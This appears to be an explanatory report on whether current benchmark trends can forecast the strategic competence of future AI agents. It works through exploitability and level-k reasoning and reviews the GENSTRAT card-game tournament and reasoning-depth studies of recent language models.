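# Forecasting the strategic competence of future AI agents from current scaling trends

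## What does it mean to forecast an agent's strategic competence?

Strategic competence is the ability to choose well when the outcome depends on other agents' choices. A bidder at an auction needs it, and so does a government deciding whether a rival's threat is serious. Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, supplies the usual ways of measuring it. Researchers now apply them to large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text. Developers increasingly let these models act on a user's behalf, as "agents". Experimenters have already had models run a small shop, trade goods in a marketplace and set prices, as Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) note in *GENSTRAT*, which tests twelve models on card games that a computer program invents.

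A forecast of how future agents will bargain, compete and cooperate usually extrapolates from test results. How useful this is depends on what the tests measure. Shadarevian and colleagues rank models by the chips they win from one another. Other tests measure how close an agent comes to equilibrium play, or how many steps ahead it reasons.

### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

A best response is an action or strategy with the highest expected payoff given a belief about what the others will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. For example, one player picks a row of a table while the other simultaneously picks a column, and the row player gains the number where the two choices meet while the column player loses the same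 amount (a negative number is a loss for the row player).

| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 2 | −1 |
| Second row | −1 | 1 |

If the row player always picks the first row, hoping for the 2, the opponent will pick right and the row player will lose 1 every time. Always picking the second row also loses 1, because the opponent will pick left. The row player can do better with a mixed strategy, which sets a probability for each action and chooses among them at random. If the row player picks the first row with probability *p*, the average payoff is 3*p* − 1 when the opponent goes left and 1 − 2*p* when the opponent goes right. Raising *p* increases the first payoff and lowers the second, so the worst-case average payoff is highest when the two are equal, at *p* = 2/5, where both are 0.2.

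The column player can do the same calculation and finds that going left with probability 2/5 holds the row player to an expected payoff of 0.2, whichever row they play. Neither player can gain by changing their mix alone, so the two mixes form the game's Nash equilibrium, and 0.2 is the game's value to the row player.

Suppose the row player tosses a coin instead. The average payoff is 0.5 against left and 0 against right, so an opponent who notices will go right and hold the row player to 0, which is 0.2 below the value of the game. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines the exploitability of a single strategy as this difference between the value of the game and the strategy's worst-case payoff. For a set of strategies, one for each player, exploitability is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response, and it is zero at equilibrium. If the coin-tosser faces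 a column player who uses the equilibrium mix, the sum is again 0.2, and only the column player could gain by switching.

Papers combine the players' possible gains in different ways, which matters when drawing one trend line through several papers. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) adds the gains up, while *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) averages them over the two players. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides the sum by twice the range of payoffs in the game. The same mistake by the coin-tosser therefore comes out as 0.2, 0.1 and about 0.03, respectively.

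Exploitability is also a worst case, and actual opponents may be nowhere near it. Against a column player on the equilibrium mix, both rows earn 0.2, so the coin-tosser's mistake doesn't lower its payoff. Against a column player who always goes left, the coin-tosser earns 0.5, while the equilibrium player still earns 0.2. The best response to that opponent is to play the first row every time, which earns 2 per round but loses 1 per round if the opponent switches to right. Equilibrium play in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent, but in this game it earns no more than that, even against a weak one.

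### Reasoning depth and the guessing game

The guarantee does not hold for games in general. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) splits equilibrium into two assumptions, that players choose rationally given their beliefs and that their beliefs about one another are correct. A player who chooses rationally can still lose badly because its beliefs about the other players are wrong.

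The standard demonstration is a guessing game. Every player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Two thirds of the average can't exceed 67, so naming anything higher makes no sense. If everyone sees that, naming anything above 45 makes no sense either, and repeating this reasoning lowers the limit toward 0. The only equilibrium is for everyone to name 0.

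Real players stop reasoning partway, and the level-k model describes where they stop. A level-0 player does not reason about the others, and the model sets that player's guess at 50, the average of a random pick. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0 and guesses 33. Level 2 best-responds to level 1 and guesses 22, level 3 guesses 15, and each further level lowers the guess by another third, towards 0. Reasoning depth is the number of "I think that you think" steps behind a choice.

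Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had 67 people in four groups play the game for money. The average first guess was about 37, so the best guess was two-thirds of that, about 25. Nobody guessed 0, and only 6 percent guessed below 10. About a quarter of the players guessed near 22, which was close to ideal. Deeper reasoning would not have helped against these players. A level 3 player would have guessed about 10 too low, while a level 1 player would have guessed about 9 too high. A level 10 player would have guessed below 1 and missed by about 24. Someone who solved the game completely and guessed 0 would have lost to people who barely thought about it.

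Much of this depends on what a deep reasoner believes about the other players. In the level-k model, every player assumes all the others are exactly one level lower, so beliefs become less accurate as the level rises. Camerer and his co-authors proposed a cognitive hierarchy model, in which a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels in their true relative proportions. An average of 1.5 steps of reasoning fitted data from many games.

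| Steps of reasoning | Level-k guess | Cognitive-hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 15 | 24 |
| 4 | 10 | 23 |
| 10 | 1 | 22 |

Under the cognitive hierarchy, extra depth does no harm but soon stops helping. Camerer and colleagues observe that players who do many steps of reasoning end up with the same beliefs, choices and payoffs as players who do one more. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) writes both models as one formula, with a single parameter that ranges from players who see only the level just below them to players who weigh every lower level correctly. In practice, the two columns differ in how much players know about their opponents, and more steps of reasoning don't provide that knowledge.

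So a guess depends on both how far a player *can* reason and how far the player thinks the others *do*. A very strong reasoner who expects ordinary opponents guesses 25 and looks like a level-2 thinker. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) separates the two by fitting a model of rock-paper-scissors in which depth of reasoning has its own parameter, while the player's belief about the opponent's level changes with the evidence from earlier rounds.

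An agent's action sometimes doesn't reveal its depth of reasoning. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which two people each claim part of a pool of goods and get nothing if their claims overlap. A level-0 player claims some bundle, a level-1 player responds by claiming everything else, and a level-2 player responds to that by claiming the original bundle. Levels 0 and 2 therefore can't be told apart by their claims.

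Closeness to equilibrium and depth can also move separately. Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw the results after each. Guesses fell steadily towards 0, as equilibrium theory would want, yet the most common depth stayed at two steps, counted from the previous round's average. The players had learned where the crowd was and were thinking no further ahead than before. A researcher who scored them by distance from 0 would have reported large progress, and one who scored them by depth would have reported none. (Both would be right.)

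The guessing game is a limited test of whether depth is useful, because a player faces a crowd and can do little to any one member of it. In the formal models that *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) builds on, when two agents deal with each other repeatedly, the shallower one cannot accurately infer the deeper one's intentions, and the deeper one can exploit this. Depth lets an agent model a simpler mind, which is useful when the agent also knows how simple that mind is.

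### The forecast as a chain of inferences

Forecasting how future agents will behave from the record of past models involves four inferences: from scale or date to test score, from test score to competence in unfamiliar situations, from competence to payoff against a given opponent, and from competence to conduct. The last two both start from competence, so a forecast of either payoff or conduct rests on three inferences. If, for illustration, each had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the forecast would be right about half the time. Forecasters often treat the inferences as one and report the confidence that belongs to the best-supported one.

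A scaling trend is a line that forecasters fit to the scores of successive models to show how performance changes with some measure of progress, such as calendar time, model size or reasoning compute (the processing a trained model does on a question before answering it). These measures do not always increase together, because a developer can release a later model that is smaller, or give the same model more reasoning compute. The slope along one measure therefore does not give the slope along another.

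Even with the axis fixed, scale may not predict score. In the worked game, exploitability cannot fall below zero, so once a model plays the 2/5 mix, no successor can score better and the trend flattens even if underlying ability keeps improving. This ceiling effect makes a forecast too low. Shadarevian and colleagues generate new and harder games partly to avoid it. A trend can also pause for unknown reasons. In their tournament, Claude Fable 5.1, which joined in September 2026, finished level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had played in the spring, though the newer model met fewer opponents, so its score is less certain.

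A model may score well on a game because it remembers the solution. Textbook games and their solutions appear throughout the text that models learn from, and Nie and colleagues found that a small model that recognised the famous games solved only 34 percent of unnamed two-by-two games. Mistaking recall for strategic skill tends to make a forecast too high. However, the ranking of models in *GENSTRAT* largely held up on six new games of other kinds, including a market and a negotiation. This is evidence about which models are better than others, but weaker evidence about how good any of them is in absolute terms.

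An agent's payoff depends on its opponent as well as its competence. The equilibrium player in the worked game earns 0.2 however skilled its opponent is, and the level-10 reasoner loses to a crowd of ordinary players. An agent therefore also has to work out what kind of opponent it faces, which is a separate skill. Zhang and Sarkar observed language models correctly identifying a non-strategic opponent from its past moves and still reasoning several steps too far. The game also limits the payoff, because no amount of skill earns the row player more than 0.2 against an opponent who plays the equilibrium.

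Conduct is what an agent does with its ability: whether it keeps a promise, presses an advantage or cooperates. Zero-sum games don't show this, because the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. These games have a unique value, and any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. Most dealings between people or firms lack both properties. If the target in the guessing game is the average itself, every number on which all the players agree is an equilibrium, as Nagel notes, and perfect reasoning will not pick one of them. In a negotiation, an agent that can work out the least the other side would accept could use that knowledge to offer exactly that amount or to propose an even split.

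A best response is best only relative to a set of payoffs, and in a test the experimenter supplies them. The models in *GENSTRAT* had instructions to win as many chips as they could on average. An agent working for a customer gets its aims from its training, instructions and situation, and even an accurate tournament result contains no information about what those aims will be.

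## How far have equilibrium accuracy and reasoning depth risen?

The largest recent set of test scores comes from the GENSTRAT tournament, which Shadarevian and colleagues published in May 2026 and later extended with three models that played in September.

### A tournament on newly invented games

GENSTRAT's program builds each game from a numbered seed, which fixes the deck, the number of private cards, the order of the phases (betting rounds, auctions, simultaneous choices, chances to peek at the opponent's cards) and the conditions that open or skip a phase. Automatic checks throw out games that run too long, favour one seat too heavily or contain rules that almost never matter. Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed, and the researchers chose 50 that differed as much as possible. Each new seed gives a new game, so a model can use general knowledge of poker but can't rely on a remembered solution.

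In one of the fifty games, each player starts with 10 chips, puts 3 into the pot and gets three cards from a deck of eight. The players bet, may peek at one of the opponent's cards at a 50 percent risk of paying a chip, draw another card and bet again. If either holds a pair, both secretly choose Press, Hold or Bluff, and chips or cards pass between them depending on the two choices. A hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king.

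In each match, two models play a single deal twice, swapping seats the second time, which removes much of the luck. Neither model knows who its opponent is or remembers earlier deals. The margin is one model's winnings minus the other's, so a model that takes 3 chips from its opponent has a margin of 6. After 40,412 matches, the researchers gave each of the twelve models a strength, chosen so that the difference between two models' strengths is as close as possible to the chip margins between them. The strengths average zero.

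| Model | Played in | Strength on all 50 games (95% interval) | Strength on the 8 hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | +0.72 (0.52 to 0.94) | +1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | April–May | +0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) | +1.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | September | +0.63 (0.42 to 0.84) | +0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | April–May | +0.63 (0.56 to 0.70) | +1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | April–May | +0.45 (0.34 to 0.56) | +0.72 |
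| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | September | +0.45 (0.24 to 0.64) | +1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | April–May | +0.16 (0.08 to 0.25) | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | April–May | +0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) | −0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (DeepSeek) | April–May | −0.14 (−0.22 to −0.06) | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | April–May | −0.47 (−0.56 to −0.39) | −1.07 |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | April–May | −0.55 (−0.64 to −0.47) | −1.22 |
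| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | April–May | −2.56 (−2.67 to −2.45) | −4.05 |

The models fall into clear groups, but their order within each group is unclear. The top four are within a tenth of a chip of one another, and their intervals overlap. The order changed somewhat when the researchers ranked models by how often they won instead of by chips. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.77, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

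Easy games hardly separate the strong models. On the easiest third, the top six all score between −0.03 (GPT-6 Astra) and +0.29. On the eight hardest, the gap between the best and worst models grows from 3.3 chips to 5.6. Some of that growth comes from higher stakes. When Shadarevian and colleagues divided each game's margins by how much its payoffs vary under random play, the gap grew by a factor of 1.35 instead of 1.7, and on the strictest scaling they tried it grew by a factor of only 1.12. Their measure of difficulty is also partly circular, because they weighted it by how far it separated the models. However, the gap is nearly the same, 5.2 chips, when the eight games are chosen by how much the best move now depends on what happens later in the deal, which they computed without any model results.

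### Play against the exact equilibrium

A ranking shows which models beat which others, but not how well any of them plays in absolute terms. To measure that, the researchers computed the equilibrium for 27 of the 50 games. Ten of the models then played against the equilibrium strategy from both seats. The five frontier models broke even, at −0.004 chips per deal with an interval from −0.24 to +0.28, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

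Breaking even with an equilibrium player is easier than it sounds, and even the coin-tosser in the previous section did it. An equilibrium opponent punishes moves that equilibrium play would never make, but not the right moves made in the wrong proportions.

The researchers also scored individual decisions. A move's regret is the number of chips it gives up compared with the best available move, if both players follow the equilibrium for the rest of the deal. Across 66,306 decisions in 24 solved games, frontier models chose a zero-regret move 98 percent of the time on the easiest third of games and 93 percent on the hardest third. For the weakest models, the share fell from 89 to 69 percent. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.1 percent overall and at least 98.6 percent in every third, while most other frontier models scored between 87 and 95 percent on the hardest third.

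The figures for the hardest third come from only two games, because most of the hard ones are too large to solve on one machine. Sampling just one of these large games turns up millions of distinct situations. The evidence of near-perfect play therefore comes almost entirely from games where the top models barely differ. Nobody knows how far the best model is from equilibrium on the games that do separate them.

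A strong equilibrium player can still lose chips to a weak opponent, as GPT-6 Astra did in an easy three-card game whose rules reveal who holds the queen. At equilibrium, a player with the jack bluffs with probability 9/13, and the queen-holder is indifferent between calling and folding. GPT-6 Astra worked this out in its written reasoning and bluffed. Llama 3.3, the weakest model in the field, called with the queen every time, so GPT-6 Astra lost six chips on each bluff. GPT-5.4 derived the same equilibrium but folded its queens, which was right against opponents who almost never bluffed. GPT-6 Astra's strength on that game was −0.95.

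No model randomised as the equilibrium requires. In situations where the equilibrium mixes two or more moves, the researchers gave each model the same prompt ten times. The strongest models nearly always gave the same answer, usually the more common of the equilibrium moves, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in only 9 percent of these situations. The calls to Google's models reused one random seed, so their answers would have repeated anyway. GPT-5.4 came closer to the equilibrium proportions than any other model, including its successor.

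The models lose little from this in the solved games. An opponent who knew exactly how a model plays in these situations, and best-responded, would gain about 0.02 chips per deal from GPT-6 Astra, 0.06 from the top models on average and 0.13 from the weakest. A full measure of exploitability would probably be higher, because this calculation holds all the model's other moves at equilibrium.

### More thinking, and games of other kinds

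Developers let users choose how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Shadarevian and colleagues played high-effort and low-effort versions of four models on identical deals against the same opponents. The high-effort version won more chips in all four comparisons:

| Model | Gain from high effort (chips per game) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.53 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.37 | −0.31 to 1.21 |
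| GPT-5.4 | +0.19 | 0.00 to 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.06 | −1.83 to 2.00 |

Only the first gain is statistically clear, and it comes from three games. The size of the numbers still matters for anyone fitting a trend. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra on all fifty games is 0.08 chips, less than half of what GPT-5.4 appears to gain from more thinking. A chart that mixes effort settings could easily show a rise between generations that comes from the setting. (Telling a model its opponent's strategy helped by more, about 0.7 chips on average.)

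The ranking carried over well to games that no model had played. Before any match, the researchers predicted each model's strength on ten new games from the same generator, and the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results. The correlation was 0.83 on ten generated card games without betting. The researchers then built six games of other kinds, including three card games about secret objectives, drafting and timing, as well as a board game with hidden terrain, a repeated market and a contract negotiation. Agreement with the original ranking ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 on single games and was 0.95 when they pooled all six.

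General ability probably doesn't fully explain this result. LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the answer they prefer, is a rough measure of general ability, and its correlation with strength on the six games is lower, at 0.72. With LMArena held fixed, the tournament ranking still had a correlation of 0.90 with the new results, though the interval is wide (0.34 to 1.00) because there were only ten models. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on LMArena and sixth in the tournament, while GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on LMArena and first in the tournament.

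These correlations are due in large part to the large gap between strong and weak models, which would show up in any reasonable game. They are poor evidence of how the top models rank against each other. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, came first on the board game but between sixth and eighth on the three new card games.

In the negotiation, two models bargained over four issues with private values. Stronger models earned more for themselves, closely following the tournament ranking (0.82), while the total value the two sides created followed it less closely (0.54). With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted a deal worth less to them than walking away.

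### Games that give every depth its own action

Reasoning about the opponent did little for the models in the tournament. Another language model scored the written reasoning behind 9,778 of their moves on planning ahead, use of the player's own cards, and opponent modelling, where the top score was for anticipating what the opponent anticipates. Higher planning scores were associated with higher winnings in games that reward planning, and the same was true of card-use scores in games that reward attention to one's own cards. Opponent-modelling scores were not associated with winnings. A single deal against a stranger gives a player little chance to learn about the opponent, so the tournament is a poor test of reasoning depth.

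Measuring reasoning depth requires games in which each depth leads to a different action. The division game from the previous section does not meet this requirement, because levels 0 and 2 make the same claim. Zhang and Sarkar (August 2026) call a game distinguishable up to some depth if no two levels up to that depth choose the same action, and they built four such games.

The simplest is a money-request game. Each of two players asks for an amount between 50 and 70 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets 8. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and asks for 70. The best response to 70 is 68, which pays 92, and the best response to 68 is 66. Each further level takes off another 2, down to 50 at level 10. The published version of this game uses different numbers, so a memorised answer doesn't help.

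A model could pass that test by repeatedly subtracting 2, without reasoning about the other players. The most elaborate of the four games prevents this. Five players sit in a ring, and each names a number up to 20 and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 10 for naming exactly 3 less than the left neighbour and a bonus of 3 for naming exactly 7 more than the right neighbour. The sequence of best responses runs 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, then returns to 20. It jumps upward when going 7 higher for the smaller bonus earns more than going 3 lower for the larger one.

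The other two games are an all-pay auction, in which both bidders pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins, and a demand game, in which two players each claim part of a total of 20. If the claims add up to 20 or less, both players get what they claimed. Otherwise, the player with the smaller claim gets 80 percent of it and the other gets nothing.

Four models played against simulated opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct depth ranged from 1 to 10. In one condition, the model read a description of how deeply its opponent reasoned. In the other, it saw only 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the level. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, first with the level described and then with it inferred.

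| Model | Money request | All-pay auction | Demand game | Ring game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |

When the level was described, three of the four models were right most of the time, even at depths that people rarely reach. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored much lower, but it came within one level of the correct answer in 91 to 100 percent of trials. Beyond depth 4, it consistently stopped one step early. Zhang and Sarkar checked every step of its written reasoning and found that it computed each best response correctly but took the wrong number of steps. The models' actions matched their stated beliefs about the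 opponent at almost every depth.

### What the drop in accuracy shows

The fall from above 80 percent to near zero in the demand game may come from the formula behind the simulated opponents rather than from an inability to read an opponent. Under this formula, opponents make more mistakes when a mistake lowers their payoff only slightly. In the money-request game, the bonus makes one action much better than the rest, so a level-1 opponent asks for 68 about 96 percent of the time. In the demand game, a claim of 18 earns nearly as much as a claim of 19, so a level-1 opponent claims 19 only about 41 percent of the time, and almost all its other claims are lower.

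Zhang and Sarkar count 18 as the correct reply to that opponent because it is the best response to 19. Against the claims this opponent actually makes, 18 earns about 5.9 on average and 15 earns about 10.5. A model that chose the best response to those claims would therefore get no credit.

Similarly, when the models faced a level-9 opponent in the money-request game, they asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials, although the scoring treats 50 as the correct answer. That opponent chooses 52 in about three quarters of its moves, so asking for 50 earns about 68 on average, less than the certain 70 from asking for 70. The models may not have worked this out, since a player who had given up reasoning would also ask for 70.

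One failure remains after this check: the models reason several steps too far against an opponent they have recognised as non-strategic. The experiment gives good evidence that current models can carry out ten steps of "I think that you think" reasoning when told how many steps to take, but much weaker evidence that they can't infer the number themselves.

### People, and the models of 2024 and 2025

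Studies by Nagel and by Camerer and colleagues found that people reason about one or two steps deep. According to Zhang and Sarkar, earlier experiments on human subjects tried to detect at most about four levels. They also report that Kader and Lee (2024) replicated a well-known set of two-person guessing games with language models and found that models trained to reason at length reasoned about three steps deep, compared with fewer than two for people.

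Older models reasoned no more deeply than people. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) had six models of the 2024 generation, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, play 15 small matrix games for 30 rounds each. They fitted a level-k model that allowed for mistakes and had a maximum level of three, and estimated the mix of levels that best explained the choices. The models' average levels ranged from 0.66 to 1.13, or from 1.03 to 1.54 when they could see the full history of earlier rounds. These estimates describe how the models played without instructions on how deeply to reason.

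The depth that models chose for themselves was higher in 2025. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) let models pick their own depth in the guessing game, with 100 trials each. OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek R1 most often stopped at level 3, and Claude 3.7 without extended thinking, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3 32B at level 4. But o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, most often went to level 9.

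The smaller model, o3-mini, reasoned to the greatest depth. The same paper shows that models can go deeper when told to, and that their errors at greater depths in the guessing game came largely from decimal arithmetic. The stronger models were therefore choosing to reason less deeply than they could, and the paper reports that their choices depended on whether they expected to face people or machines. A plot of chosen depth against model size would fall from o3-mini to o3, but this would not mean that o3 is the weaker reasoner.

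| Who | Typical depth | How the researchers obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| People (Camerer and colleagues) | 1.5 on average | Model fitted to choices in many games |
| Six models of 2024 (Liu and colleagues) | 0.7 to 1.1 on average | Model fitted to choices in 15 matrix games |
| Eight models of 2025 (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli) | 3 or 4 most often, with one at 9 | Models chose their own depth in the guessing game |
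| Four models of 2026 (Zhang and Sarkar) | Up to 10 | A description stated the opponent's level |

The values increase down the table, but the rows don't all measure the same thing. Liu and colleagues set a ceiling of 3, so they couldn't have found a higher value, and the last row records what models can do when prompted. The rise from about one step to three or four is probably real, since both rows describe unprompted play. The size of the rise depends on the games, and nobody has run all these models on the same test.

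### Whether size alone is enough

The 2025 results raise the question of whether bigger models reason more deeply. In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues tested 22 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 13 small matrix games, with 30 trials per game. They fitted a behavioral model in which reasoning depth varies around an average and players choose better-paying actions more often, but not always the best one. Three models trained for long reasoning (OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek R1) led on most games, and six models scored higher than people on a game with human data.

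Larger models did not consistently score higher. Meta's Llama 3.1 comes in versions with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the smaller version outscored the larger one in 8 of the 13 games. Longer written reasoning didn't consistently help either, and o1 and DeepSeek R1 wrote their shortest reasoning chains in the kinds of games they played best.

Depth estimates also vary so much between games that it is doubtful whether a model has a single reasoning depth. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.08 in the basic competitive game and 3.55 in the basic cooperative one. OpenAI's o1 scored 4.74 and 2.80 in those games, but 0.14 in a prisoner's dilemma type of game. Jia and colleagues read o1's reasoning and found that it almost always looked for the option with the best worst case. This is sound play in a competitive game but merely cautious when both players could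 gain, and such caution gets a low depth score under the model fitted to the choices.

These estimates also have a ceiling, where they can't distinguish between models. In one game with uncertain payoffs, five models have the same score, 4.225, most likely because all five chose the same action in every trial.

Models from different developers differ in training data and methods as well as size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a single-author working draft, avoids this problem by testing six sizes of one model family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the guessing game, guesses fell with size across four of the six models at the middle temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's output is). This is modest evidence, since four sizes would fall in this order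 by chance once in 24 times.

The other two sizes did not fit the pattern. The 32-billion model guessed 44.4 at every temperature. That is less than one step on the level-k scale, but it is also two thirds of two thirds of 100, so it could equally come from a player who started from 100 and eliminated impossible answers twice. The 3-billion model guessed about 0.9 when Teo ran it in a heavily compressed form, 44.5 with lighter compression and 39.2 with even less. Storing the model's weights with less compression moved its apparent depth from near-perfect equilibrium play to almost none.

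Teo's second game was a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, four players hold 20 tokens each, and every token put into a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of them. Each player does best by contributing nothing, even though the group does best if everyone contributes. Model size had no detectable effect on the opening contribution. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised it the most.

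Larger models raised their contributions more when told that the others would contribute more. Teo told each model what the others would contribute on average and recorded how much it contributed in response. For every extra token from the others, the 1.5-billion-parameter model added 0.12 to 0.23 tokens, the 7-billion model 0.25 to 0.34, and the 32-billion model 0.47 to 0.70. People typically add 0.5 to 0.7.

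None of this carried over into learning during play. People in the same game lower their contributions by about 0.9 tokens per round as they see others free-ride. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose slightly at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round on average. When Teo announced the last round, in which a player who thinks ahead has reason to stop contributing, the 32-billion-parameter model kept contributing as before at all but one temperature.

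### What has risen and what has not

The clearest gain is in long games where the best move depends on what comes later, and most of it came before the summer of 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's flagship of 2025, by 0.42 chips per game over 700 paired deals. The models that played in September showed no similar gain in direct play against their spring counterparts. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.4 by 0.02 chips over 260 paired deals, and Claude Fable 5.1 lost to Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.08 over 170. On the eight hardest games, both newer models have higher estimated strength, by 0.3 to 0.4 chips, but the intervals overlap. With only one clear step, the series does not establish steady improvement. The reasoning depth that models choose unprompted has also risen, from about one step to three or four, but these figures come from different tests.

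Equilibrium accuracy has reached its ceiling in games where the equilibrium is easy to compute. In the solved games, GPT-6 Astra could improve less than 1 percent of its decisions. The depth tests are nearly at their ceiling too, because the money-request game allows at most ten levels of reasoning and three of four models already answer most of its questions correctly when they know the opponent's level.

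Randomisation hasn't improved between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, and if anything it has got slightly worse. Reasoning about the opponent has also shown no benefit yet in the tournament. Teo's experiment isn't enough to conclude that learning over rounds has failed to improve too, because it used Qwen 2.5, which dates from 2024, and the largest version he tested is small by current standards. He cites a broader benchmark in which larger models stop cooperating in an announced last round, so this ability may already have appeared in models larger than those he tested.

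## Do the test scores measure strategic reasoning?

In each of these tests, a model reads a description of a game and writes a reply, and a program turns the reply into a move and scores it. A score can rise without any gain in strategic reasoning if the model has memorised the solution, if the program mishandles some replies, or if the wording happens to favour the right move.

### Famous games and anonymous ones

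Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models retrieve the solutions of famous games from their training text instead of computing them from the payoffs. On his account, people depart from the textbook solution because their ability to calculate is limited, and models avoid this error in famous games because they skip the calculation. In games they haven't read about, he expects models to make different errors, which reflect patterns in their training text.

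The studies he collects fit this poorly. The textbook solution to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is to defect. But in the only firm figures he found on cooperation, from a 2023 study by Brookins and DeBacker, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time and people 37 percent. If the model had retrieved the solution, it would have cooperated less than people.

Nie and colleagues provide better evidence of recall. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, an Alibaba model with 9 billion parameters, on anonymous games, which are tables of random whole numbers between −9 and 9 with no name or story. The model had to give a mixed strategy for each player. Nie and colleagues counted an answer as a success if its exploitability, divided by twice the range of payoffs, was below 0.10. This threshold is fairly lenient, since a model that proposed a coin toss for both players in the worked game from the first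 section would score 0.083 and pass.

The model also had four attempts at each game, and one good attempt was enough to count the game as solved. A user who doesn't know the equilibrium can't tell which of the four answers is best, so the success rate of the first answer is a better guide to how useful the model is. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each player solved.

| Player | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
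|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, best of four | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Equal probability on every option | 18 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Always the option with the best worst case | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on solved games, best of four | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |
| The same trained model, first answer only | 100 | 84 | 33 | 12 |

Before training, the model did much worse than a simple rule that never randomises. Most of the 2×2 games therefore had an acceptable answer that involved no randomising, and the model missed it. Showing it three solved examples lowered its 2×2 score to 10 percent. Nie and colleagues think the model was copying the pattern of the examples. They write that it plays textbook games perfectly but give few details of that test, so the failure on anonymous games is better established than the size of the gap between the two kinds of game.

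The researchers then trained the model on 2×2 and 3×3 games, using solutions from a conventional solver. Training took about four hours on one graphics processor, and the number of parameters adjusted was less than 1 percent of the model's total. Success on 5×5 games, which were not in the training set, rose from 2 to 61 percent. The improvement seems to come from real calculation, because reordering the rows and columns or adding a constant to every payoff barely changed the quality of the answers. A second method rewarded the model for low exploitability without showing it any solutions. Its three runs scored 58, 40 and 14 percent on 5×5 games, an average of 37 percent. On a plot of scores over time, the jump from 2 to 61 percent would look like the arrival of a new generation of models.

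The gains did not extend to 12×12 games, where the model trained on solutions succeeded about 1 percent of the time. It failed when many options were worth considering at once, and neither prompt length nor table size explains the failures. The model still solved 83 percent of 3×3 games when irrelevant text made the prompt as long as a 12×12 one, and 95 percent when the researchers hid the 3×3 game inside a 12×12 table by adding options that no sensible player would choose.

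Part of the difficulty was writing out the answer. Training on games up to 5×5 roughly doubled success on 7×7 games, but at 12×12 the model produced no readable lists of probabilities. After it was trained to show its working, it produced readable answers again, but only 4 percent of them were good enough.

Larger tables are not always harder, however. When Nie and colleagues drew the payoffs from a bell curve instead, a player could ignore the payoffs, give every option the same probability, and still pass 63 percent of the 12×12 games and all of the 20×20 ones.

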